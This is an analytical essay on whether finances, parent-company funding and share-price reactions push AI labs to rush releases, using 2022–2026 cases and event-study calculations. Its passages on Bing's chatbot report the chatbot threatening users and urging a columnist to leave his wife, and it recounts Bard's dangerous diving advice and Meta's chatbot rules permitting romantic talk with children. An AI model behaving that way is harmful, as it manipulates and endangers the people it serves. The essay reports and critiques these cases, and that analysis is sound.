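Judging by its accounts, Anthropic is unlikely to have rushed releases in 2026 because it was short of cash. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), it took in $3.93 billion more than it spent on operations in the first half of the year, or about $3.45 billion more after buying equipment. It reported a loss of about $80 billion for the same period, mostly from an accounting charge on notes that investors could convert into shares, because the notes had risen sharply in value along with the company.

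In the third quarter, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It spent $5 billion on computing power at short notice, which costs much more than computing power booked years ahead, and $2 billion on matching employees' donations. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million. But *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company still had access to $146.6 billion at the end of September, including an unused credit line. At the third quarter's rate of spending, that would have lasted about two years with no revenue.

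Anthropic could therefore easily afford to delay one model. Its revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a delay had pushed all of that growth back by a month, third-quarter revenue would have been about $1.8 billion lower, or just over 1% of the money available. This rough estimate leaves out customers who might have moved to a rival, but the loss would have had to be many times larger to threaten the company.

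Reported totals for Anthropic's computing power contracts vary widely, mainly because they count different things. The highest, reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), comes from the amended prospectus of 2 November. The others date from the first public version a week earlier.

| Reported total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
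| At least $475bn | Cloud computing from the main suppliers | Kahn |
| $630bn | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment | Tully |
| Up to $750bn | Cloud computing plus leased chips | Kahn |
| About $800bn | Computing commitments overall, rounded | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4bn | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September | Rijo |

The last figure is the best one to use because it is the most recent and comes directly from the company. Nearly all of it is for computing and infrastructure. It excludes an estimated $150–175 billion in other computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The total may therefore exceed $1 trillion.

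Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, Kahn reported. Tully found that 70% of the $630 billion in the seven contracts he examined was non-cancellable. That comes to $441 billion, about 40 times what customers had committed to buy.

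Some of the financing also grows more expensive over time. The chipmaker Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic instead of rent for its equipment. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it in cash. At 9%, the debt would double in just under eight years if Anthropic repaid nothing. This leaves Anthropic with more cash now, but it will need more revenue later to repay the debt.

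Delaying a model launch by a month doesn't change how much Anthropic owes. The contracts become dangerous if growth stays slow long enough to use up the company's reserves. Spread evenly over 20 years, $895.4 billion would be about $45 billion a year, less than the $68 billion a year that Anthropic was earning in the third quarter. Over ten years, it would be about $90 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic was earning, even before salaries and other expenses. The actual payments don't follow either schedule, but Williams concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for Anthropic to recover its spending.

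OpenAI may face even more of this pressure, though it doesn't have to publish accounts like Anthropic's. In November 2025 Altman put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its annualised revenue was around $20 billion. CNBC reported that by February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030. Both spending figures are now old, and OpenAI can reduce plans more easily than signed contracts.

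Compute commitments have thus largely replaced a shortage of cash as the financial pressure on the two biggest independent labs. A lab running out of money has a reason to rush one particular model before investors decide, while a lab with full reserves and huge compute contracts can spare a few weeks for tests but needs a steady succession of better models for years. That pressure would show up less in any single launch than in short intervals between launches and in rules that make a long pause unlikely.

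Anthropic may soon have to meet its contracts while following a stricter part of its safety policy. In the November amendment, it told investors that it might "imminently" reach the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to Rijo, reaching it would trigger extra safety rules. Anthropic can pay for a one-month delay to a model many times over, but if the rules held up its best models for a year or two while rivals continued, it might no longer be able to afford both the policy and the contracts.

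## Does a profitable parent company let a lab wait?

Anthropic has to pay for its computing contracts from its own sales and whatever investors will add. Alphabet funds Google DeepMind, and Meta and Microsoft fund their own AI teams. A month's delay can't bankrupt any of these parent companies, so none of them has to release a doubtful model to survive. They also own famous products whose reputations a bad model could damage. If only those two points mattered, AI divisions would be more careful than independent labs.

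### No need to worry about the bill

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis sold the company to Google in 2014 partly because he expected the research to be expensive. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, argues that Google's cash let the lab's scientists pursue basic research without worrying as much about revenue.

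Hassabis made a similar point about advertising in January 2026, just after OpenAI announced that it would put ads in ChatGPT. He was "a little bit surprised" that OpenAI had moved so early, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026). He said Google had no plans for ads in its Gemini assistant and felt no "immediate pressure" to make "knee-jerk decisions like that". Tom's Guide quoted him as suggesting that OpenAI might feel it needed more revenue.

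He was probably right that Google could wait to see how users reacted, though he was talking about a competitor and his own salary came largely from advertising. In the same interview he said that commercial pressure was "actually driving the right type of behavior", because business customers demand guarantees about safety and security. Anthropic's defenders say the same about Anthropic's customers. If this is true, protecting a lab from commercial pressure would help safety in some ways and harm it in others.

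DeepMind's founders were not always happy with the arrangement. According to Mallaby, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman got the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards separating the lab from Google, and their lawyers and bankers spent three years trying to persuade Google to agree. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the founders wanted a nonprofit-like structure because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google refused. If Google had agreed, DeepMind would have had its own mission and governance, but it would have needed far more than $1 billion from investors to keep up with OpenAI.

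### Google waits, then hurries

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, but let the public try only a limited version. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and two weeks later employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, and Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, answered that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They worried that the system would give convincing but wrong answers. Gizmodo contrasted their position with that of start-ups that have little to lose.

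Pichai gave much the same explanation in April 2026. He said Google had held its technology back because it wasn't yet safe and reliable enough, and denied that the company had missed the rise of chatbots (The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026)). This fits Shavell's theory that a company with more to lose takes more care, though here the potential loss is reputation rather than damages.

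Google may also have waited to protect its advertising revenue. It earns money when people click on advertisements next to search results, and a chatbot that answers directly gives them less reason to click. Google had both safety and commercial reasons to wait, so the episode can't show how much it would have given up for safety alone.

Google's caution didn't last. ChatGPT's success set off a "code red" inside the company, which announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, about eight weeks after the meeting. Alphabet's share price fell sharply after Bard's first advertisement was found to contain a factual error, but Google opened the product to the public on 21 March anyway. The company was as rich as before and had just as much to lose from a bad answer, but it now also risked looking slow if it waited.

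### The warnings about Bard

Two Google reviewers who assessed the risks of AI products tried to stop Bard's launch in March 2023, the New York Times reported the following month. They thought Bard produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. Jen Gennai, who ran the company's responsible innovation group, removed the recommendation against release from their assessment. Bloomberg reported that employees who tried Bard had called it a "pathological liar" and "worse than useless". Bard had given one of them scuba diving advice that could have led to serious injury or death.

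Gennai said that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She also said that it was not the reviewers' role to decide whether the launch went ahead. Senior managers had judged that a limited experiment with guardrails and warnings was appropriate, and Google did start with a waiting list in two countries.

Google overrode an internal review, which is one of the six ways to cut a safety corner. However, the waiting list was a real precaution, and a chatbot that invents facts is a much smaller danger than those that labs' safety frameworks now cover. The episode still weakens the argument that a profitable parent lets a lab wait, because Alphabet had made about $60 billion in profit the year before and could easily have paid for more tests.

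### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft moved even faster, launching a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023 that used an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Within days, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot insulted and threatened them. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and on 17 February it limited each conversation to five questions.

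Microsoft had some warning of this behaviour. In November 2022 a user in India, where the company was testing a chatbot, had complained on its support forum about rude and stubborn answers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used the model, then confirmed that some of them had and that the board had approved them only afterwards.

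Two internal messages help explain why one of the most profitable companies in the world skipped that safety step. In a recording obtained by the newsletter Platformer, John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president, told the company's AI ethics team in October 2022 that pressure from the top to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed" was "very, very high". The New York Times reported that another executive, Sam Schillace, had written that it would be a fatal error to worry at that moment about things that could be fixed later. Microsoft cut most of the ethics team in October 2022 and the rest in March 2023, though it said it was increasing its overall spending on responsible AI.

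Microsoft also had little to lose in search, where Bing's share of the market was tiny. It told investors that each extra percentage point of the search advertising market would bring in about $2 billion in revenue a year. A parent company's reputation protects the public best when the new product competes with something the parent already sells, but a parent trying to break into a rival's market has an incentive to release sooner.

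Microsoft has shown that it can wait. In June 2024 it postponed Recall, a Windows feature that takes regular pictures of the user's screen so that AI can search them, after security researchers showed how easily an intruder could read them. It redesigned the feature and released it ten months later. Few start-ups could have delayed a major product for so long. But Microsoft had already announced a launch date when the outside researchers exposed the problem, so its own checks had failed to stop a serious defect.

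### Who decides when a model is ready?

An AI division makes models for the rest of its company as well as for its own customers. In early 2026, Hassabis described DeepMind as the "engine room" of Google, building engines that other departments use, according to the Chinese commentary *谷歌AI人事动荡* (肖, 2026). The teams behind search, cloud computing, phones and office software all plan around the next Gemini model. If tests delay it, the managers of those teams have to explain why their own products are late too, and may know little about the tests.

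Their products also reach a great many people at once. In May 2024 Google put AI-written summaries at the top of search results for everyone in the United States, and some of the summaries advised people to put glue on pizza or eat rocks. Google said such answers were rare and corrected many of them, but it had skipped the stage when a small company finds its mistakes while its audience is still small. By October 2026 the Gemini app alone had a billion users, according to 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026). Audience size now separates the two kinds of company less clearly than it once did, since ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by late 2025.

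The people who run the lab may not have final say either. In 2024 Gemini's image generator produced historically absurd pictures, such as racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and Google suspended its ability to draw people. Hassabis then asked for more control and got it, according to *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026). In August 2026 control moved back towards head office. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he was stepping down as DeepMind's CEO to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, and reports to Pichai.

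Google says that Hassabis chose to return to science, and he had been handing over duties for about a year, but Constantin notes competing accounts of his reasons. Kavukcuoglu now has the final say on DeepMind's major decisions, according to 智东西's *谷歌大调整内幕* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026) noted fresh concern that Google was absorbing the lab. Cai's *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (2026) reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had been urging key AI staff to commit fully to Gemini to catch up with rivals.

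The person who decides on a Gemini release therefore answers directly to the chief executive of a listed company, though none of this shows that Kavukcuoglu will be less careful than Hassabis. Jeff Dean, who left Google in the same week to start a public benefit corporation, told the New York Times that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest. A month later, Altman gave much the same reason for keeping OpenAI private.

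### A long delay, for another reason

The reshuffle came while Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was late. Google had planned to release it in June 2026 and still hadn't by mid-August, which is the best recent example of a division that waited. An independent lab would be uncomfortable explaining such a delay to its investors. Google released smaller models in the meantime, and its cloud revenue for the third quarter was double that of a year earlier, although the flagship was unavailable for about half the quarter. Part of the demand came from other AI labs, which rent Google's chips, so Alphabet earned money from its rivals' progress while its own model was late.

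The delay hurt Alphabet in other ways. Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, had left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had left for Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% when it announced the changes at DeepMind. But the company was never in danger, as the deep-pockets argument implies.

However, the people who spoke to Reuters said that the model was late mainly because it trailed its rivals at tasks such as writing software. Meta likewise postponed the largest version of its Llama 4 model in 2025 because engineers were struggling to improve it. In both cases the parent had the money to wait, but the purpose was to improve performance rather than safety. Safety testers may gain little from such a delay, since each round of retraining changes the model and they have to repeat much of their work. Google's delay shows that it can fund two extra months of work, but not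 that it would do so to finish testing a model that was otherwise ready to sell.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

A case from 2025 is closer to that situation. On 25 March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that this seemed to break promises Google had made at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published a six-page card about three weeks later. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington research group, called it "meager", according to Fortune.

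Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report once the model became generally available. Its main defence was that the March version was experimental. That would be more persuasive if Google had limited the release to a few selected testers, but within a week it had offered the model free to anyone with an account.

Campaigners also objected to what the card left out. According to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, the card didn't mention outside testers until an update on 28 April, which didn't name them. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of advanced AI, argued that Google had broken the spirit of one of the Seoul commitments by publishing late, and had clearly broken another by not saying whether governments had taken part in the tests.

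In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed PauseAI's open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The lawmakers asked the company to set a timetable for publishing safety reports with future models. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was honouring the commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5. Google has since said it gave the institute access only after the model's release.

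The late card counts as a cut corner, because Google had promised the report and normally published one. It is weaker evidence that Google cut corners on the tests themselves, which it may well have finished on time. A shortage of money can't explain the delay. OpenAI likewise released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.

When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card the same day. The letter had no legal force, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. A model doesn't count as deployed if outsiders have access mainly to evaluate it, so a company could still try to argue that an "experimental" release is exempt, though that would be hard to argue for a free product with millions of users.

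### Meta's chatbots and its reviewers

The most troubling episode at a Big Tech company involved rules that staff had approved, not a rushed test. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved them, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, said such examples were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

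In this case, the safety review took place, but the reviewers approved the danger. Reuters also reported, citing current and former employees, that Mark Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious with the chatbots and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. According to a message in court papers from a lawsuit by New Mexico, made public in January 2026, staff had pushed for parental controls, but product leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively.

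Meta earns more when people spend longer in its apps, many of which teenagers already use, so this is a clear case of product-line pressure. But Zuckerberg also holds most of the shareholder votes, so the episode may reflect his power more than a general pattern among rich parent companies.

The response came in several steps:

- In August 2025 Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm or suicide with teenagers, and a US senator opened an investigation.
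- In September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots. They included Alphabet, OpenAI and xAI as well as Meta, so the problem wasn't confined to one funding model.
- In October California passed a law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026.
- In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version.

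In August 2026 Meta also reached a $10 billion settlement with a group of state attorneys general over young people's safety. According to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), it could pay the states about $18 billion over ten years, depending partly on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate. The dispute was about the effect of Meta's products on teenagers' mental health and began well before the chatbot rules became public, so the settlement wasn't a penalty for those rules. The states could collect far more from Meta than from a start-up, which should have made Meta careful. But Meta could also absorb the charge more easily, and it still made an operating profit of $13 billion in the quarter that included it.

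Meta has also changed how it reviews new features. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of risks to privacy and society. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a change before it went out. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues. Documents seen by NPR showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation.

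Automated checks can be more consistent than tired reviewers, and most updates to an app are harmless. But the checks are risky because they rely on answers from the people who want to launch. A sceptical colleague might notice something the product team failed to mention in the questionnaire. On the published evidence, Meta weakened this safeguard, though nobody outside the company can tell how many bad launches the old system had prevented.

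### Is there still plenty of cash?

It has also become less certain that a profitable parent has cash to spare. In March 2026, Axios wrote that Google was using less debt for its AI expansion than the other large cloud companies. But later that year, both Alphabet and Meta reported negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Alphabet | Meta |
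|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | $40.6bn | $13.0bn |
| Capital spending | $51.4bn | $34.9bn |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1bn | −$2.1bn |
| Free cash flow a year earlier | $24.5bn | $10.6bn |
| Capital spending planned for 2026 | $195–205bn | $135–145bn |

Alphabet's free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row. To cover the gap, the company issued $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, and it bought back no stock, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Its long-term debt was nearly six times what it had been a year earlier, according to 凤凰网.

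The company had already turned to shareholders for money in June. Bloomberg's *Alphabet to Raise $80 Billion in Equity for AI Spending* (2026) described a package of $30 billion in share offerings, $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway and a $40 billion programme for selling shares gradually on the open market. Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* put the new capital at about $50 billion, because $30 billion of the programme only changes how Alphabet pays the taxes on its employees' shares.

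Meta hasn't announced plans to raise new capital, but it is creating a class of non-voting shares that would let it do so without weakening Zuckerberg's control. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the company still had over $82 billion in cash and securities. At the third quarter's rate, that would cover the shortfall for almost ten years. A New Mexico judge has ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over an older privacy scandal, which would use up nearly a third of that money if the company loses its appeal.

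Neither company is short of money in the way a struggling start-up is. Alphabet would have broken even in the third quarter if it had spent 18% less on new equipment, and it still generated $19.7 billion of free cash flow over the previous twelve months. Some of the recent drain may be temporary, as Alphabet put $11 billion into inventory in the first nine months of the year. Both companies, and Microsoft, could easily afford a few more weeks of tests.

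Concern about the share price, the pressure Stein described, has grown because Alphabet now regularly sells new shares. Its shares fell by nearly 13% the day after the October results, losing more than $500 billion of market value, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). Most of that fall costs the company nothing directly. But if Alphabet had sold its $12.4 billion of new shares at the lower price, it would have had to issue 15% more of them, costing existing owners about $1.9 billion. That is the cost to weigh against the benefit of waiting, and Alphabet can reduce it by choosing when to sell, which a lab in the middle of a funding round can't do.

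Alphabet may have less freedom to choose in 2027. It expects its capital spending to rise to about $300 billion that year (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). In the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in $127 billion, 13% more than a year earlier. If that growth continued, they would bring in roughly $210 billion in 2027, and Alphabet would need about $90 billion more from reserves, lenders and shareholders. That is slightly more than Anthropic raised in its public share sale in November 2026.

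## Do stock market reactions push listed companies to launch?

Alphabet will probably have to raise more money from shareholders and lenders in 2027, which gives its managers more reason to care what investors think of its AI models. A common worry is that this kind of pressure makes listed companies launch too early, because investors sell shares in companies that look slow and managers want to keep the price up. This worry is justified only if share prices react to AI news, managers respond to those reactions, and they respond by skipping safety steps. There is good evidence that prices react, mixed evidence on whether managers respond, and very little evidence that they skip safety steps as a result.

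### How an event study works

A share may fall because of bad news about the company or because the whole market fell that day. Economists separate the two with an event study. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, described the standard method, which has four steps:

1. Take the share's daily returns over some months before the news and fit a line relating them to the market's returns. The line gives α, the share's average return when the market doesn't move, and β, how far the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%.
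2. Use the line to predict the share's return on the day of the news.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return.
4. Compare the abnormal return with the share's unexplained moves on ordinary days. If it is more than about twice their standard deviation, chance alone would produce it less than one time in twenty.

With R for the share's return and Rm for the market's, the formula is:

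**AR = R − (α + βRm)**

More elaborate versions add other predictors, but for short periods EventStudyTools' *Expected return models* recommends this simple one.

Bard's launch makes a good example. On 8 February 2023 Reuters pointed out that an advertisement for Google's chatbot contained a false claim about a space telescope. Alphabet's main shares had closed at $107.64 the day before and now closed at $99.37. That was a fall of 7.68%, or about $100 billion of market value. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by 1.11%. Stock Analysis' *Alphabet Inc. (GOOGL)* put the company's β at 1.21 in September 2026, and α is usually too small to matter on a single day. So:

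AR = −7.68% − (0 + 1.21 × −1.11%) = −6.3%

The market's fall therefore explains only about $17 billion of the loss. A proper study would estimate β from prices in 2022, but any value between 1 and 1.5 gives an abnormal return between −6.6% and −6.0%. If Alphabet's unexplained daily moves have a standard deviation of 1.5%, a plausible round number, the unexplained fall that day was more than four times as large.

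The method can't show which piece of news moved the price when several arrive together. It also assumes that the news doesn't affect the companies used for comparison, which is often false in AI. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of bad news for the chip maker Intel that lifts its rival AMD. An industry index that includes AMD then rises, and Intel's loss looks larger than it is.

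### Punished for a mistake or for being late?

The table applies the same rough calculation, with the same β, to five episodes at Alphabet.

| Date | News | Alphabet | S&P 500 | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2023 | Error in Bard's advertisement | −7.7% | −1.1% | −6.3% |
| 10 May 2023 | Google shows new AI tools | +4.1% | +0.4% | +3.6% |
| 26 February 2024 | Gemini's false historical images | −4.4% | −0.4% | −4.0% |
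| 27 January 2025 | Investors react to R1, a cheap rival model that DeepSeek released on 20 January | −4.2% | −1.5% | −2.4% |
| 15–17 July 2026 | The Chinese lab Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | −6.5% | −1.5% | −4.7% |

Investors may have sold Alphabet shares because Bard made a mistake or because Google seemed to be behind. Microsoft had launched Bing's chatbot the day before the shares fell, and on the day of the fall Google held an event in Paris that showed little new. People often cite the fall as proof that investors punish carelessness, but managers would test more only if they blamed the mistake, and would test less if they blamed the delay.

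The fall in Google's share price over Gemini's images is a clearer case of investors punishing a fault, because the product was already on sale and the news was about its failures. Shareholders lost roughly $80 billion. Google had suspended pictures of people four days before the fall, so the share price can't have caused that decision, but the company kept the feature switched off for about six months. A reaction like this gives companies a reason to be careful, but mainly about faults that users can photograph and share, and much less about a dangerous ability that only specialist testers would find.

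The gain in May 2023 shows that investors also reward progress. Fortune (2023) put the increase in Alphabet's value after the presentation at $115 billion. Google opened its new AI search only to people who joined a waiting list, though it also offered Bard in many more countries. Investors were evidently willing to pay for a product most people couldn't use yet, as they were when Anthropic restricted Mythos.

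### The cost of being overtaken

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the two Chinese launches in the table. DeepSeek's low reported costs made investors doubt that AI would need so many chips, and Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. Kimi K3 was nearly as good as the best American models and not especially cheap, so it was mainly another competitor. Nvidia fell by only 4.6%, while Meta lost 5.2% and Microsoft 0.5%. Both periods were in earnings season, and the second also included renewed fighting between the United States and Iran and a wider fall in chip shares. Taboga therefore treats the figures as descriptions, not as estimates of what the launches caused.

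The largest losses were at Moonshot's listed Chinese rivals. Zhipu AI, which had offered the best freely downloadable model until then, fell by 35.1%, and MiniMax fell by 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent also run large AI labs but lost only 0.7% and 1.3%, and Xiaomi rose. These three companies sell many things besides AI. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) reports a similar pattern around news about AI agents in February 2026, with the sharpest falls among service companies whose revenue the technology threatened most.

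Such a fall can be expensive for a lab that still needs money. In September Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, raised $5 billion by selling new shares and convertible bonds. Raising it all from shares, at a price still 35% below July's, would have meant issuing about 54% more of them than at July's price. Those extra shares would have been worth $2.7 billion in July. This cost is the investor penalty F from the rule for when to wait, and it is largest for a listed independent lab that has just lost its lead.

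American labs may be less exposed. Futures contracts that track the value of private companies fell 1.8% for Anthropic and 5% for OpenAI after Kimi K3's release. But few people trade these contracts, so their prices are unreliable.

### Launches, delays and spending

Launching a model often doesn't raise a company's share price, although it should if investors punish companies for being overtaken. Alphabet's shares fell by 2.3% during the keynote at Google's developer conference in May 2025, according to Switzer. They slipped again on 1 October 2026, after Google launched Gemini 4 Argon, although other technology shares rose (Moadel, 2026, *Alphabet Slips After Gemini 4 Argon Launch as Tech Sector Rises*). Investors may have expected both launches, or hoped for better ones. Share prices respond to how news differs from what investors already expected, so a company can't rely on releasing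 a model on time to raise its share price.

Research on larger samples doesn't show a dependable reward either:

- Terada (2025), in *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?*, found that ChatGPT's release had no significant effect on the shares of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta or Microsoft. Microsoft and Apple did gain when they added OpenAI's technology to products they already sold.
- Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied releases by frontier developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Companies whose shares moved most closely with AI use beat those least connected to it by 1.7% over five days. After adjustment for other known influences, the gap was 0.9% and only weakly significant. It also doesn't measure the gain to the developer that launched the model.
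- Keil, Martin and Schiereck, in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, examined 526 AI announcements by large European companies from 2015 to 2024. The average return over three days was −0.176%.
- Kurter and Bhatti, in *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, found only a marginal effect across 138 announcements by 53 large British companies between 2019 and 2023.
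- Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, looked at 47 model releases and found that bond yields tended to fall around closed models and rise around freely downloadable ones. The results for shares were too noisy to support a firm conclusion.

The two European studies mostly cover companies that use AI, so they say little about the pressure on a company that builds frontier models.

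Share prices have reacted less to delays than concerns about impatient shareholders would suggest. Meta's shares fell by about 2% on 15 May 2025, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the largest Llama 4 model would be late. A move of that size is ordinary, and the reason for the delay, the model's disappointing performance, was itself bad news. Microsoft's shares barely moved after it postponed Recall for security reasons in June 2024, but Recall was a small part of its business. How investors would react to the most important kind of delay is unknown, because no listed developer has yet announced that it was holding back its best model for several months purely to finish safety tests.

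In 2026, Alphabet's shareholders worried more about the company's spending than about its slowness. Its shares fell in June over the cost of AI (Reuters, *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow*, 2026), and their fall of nearly 13% after its October results was larger than any in the table. Shareholders who want lower spending could slow the race by making companies build less, but they could also make it less safe if managers cut testers before data centres.

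News about a private lab can cause such falls in other companies' shares. In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets. Shares in Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave, which all depend partly on OpenAI's success, each fell more than 4%, according to Asia Business Daily's *All Three Major New York Indices Close Lower*. OpenAI denied the report, and some of the shares recovered part of their losses. OpenAI's backers and suppliers have share prices to protect, and they may pass some of that pressure on to the lab when it next needs money from them.

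### When the leaders called for a slowdown

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their most advanced models more slowly, and Altman and Musk agreed. When markets opened on Monday, shareholders had their clearest chance so far to punish companies for caution. The table combines closing figures from Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026), Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) and APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026).

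| Shares | Change on 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.5% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% |
| Arm, Marvell and Applied Materials (chips and chip equipment) | −7.1% to −9.7% |
| SoftBank, in Tokyo | −10.7% |
| SpaceX | −2% |
| S&P 500 technology sector | −1.7% |
| S&P 500 communication services sector | +2.8% |
| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Okta (computer security) | +12% to +14% |

That morning Alphabet had been up by almost 2%, Microsoft by 1.6% and Meta by 1.4%, while Amazon was down by 1.6% (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*). Taken together, the gains at Alphabet and Meta almost certainly lasted until the close. The two companies make up more than half of the communication services sector, so if neither had gained, the rest of the sector would have had to rise by more than 5.6% to produce the sector's gain. It is less certain that Microsoft's gain lasted, because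 it belongs to the technology sector, which fell. *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reported a 7% rise at Meta, but that figure covers the whole week up to Monday morning, and most of the rise came before Amodei's essay.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. He said that if progress slowed, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop building data centres and earn money from the ones they already had, while chip makers would lose sales to them. Another analyst, Dan Ives, argued that Meta could use a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up.

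The day's prices are evidence against the claim that shareholders always punish caution, at least at Big Tech companies. However, Amodei was asking for a slowdown across the industry, which would spare each company the risk of falling behind. Investors who sold Alphabet after Kimi K3 and bought it on 14 September may have been consistent, disliking the loss of ground to a rival but not minding if everyone went more slowly. If only one company delayed a model, investors might react very differently.

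The prices also suggest that a slowdown would be harder on independent labs, which need growing sales to meet their compute commitments. SoftBank's fall fits this explanation, but Altman had also said that weekend that OpenAI would postpone its listing, delaying SoftBank's chance to sell shares.

Other news makes it hard to draw conclusions from one day's share prices. Oil prices were rising because of the war, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and investors expected an interest rate rise that week. Many may also have doubted that anything would change. Luria pointed out that no lab had announced a halt to training, and Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS called the debate a considerable new risk for chip makers but didn't expect a fundamental slowdown. Musk was the only one of the three executives whose company was listed at the time. If SpaceX moves roughly in line with the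 market, its abnormal return was about −1.5%, too small to distinguish from ordinary daily price changes.

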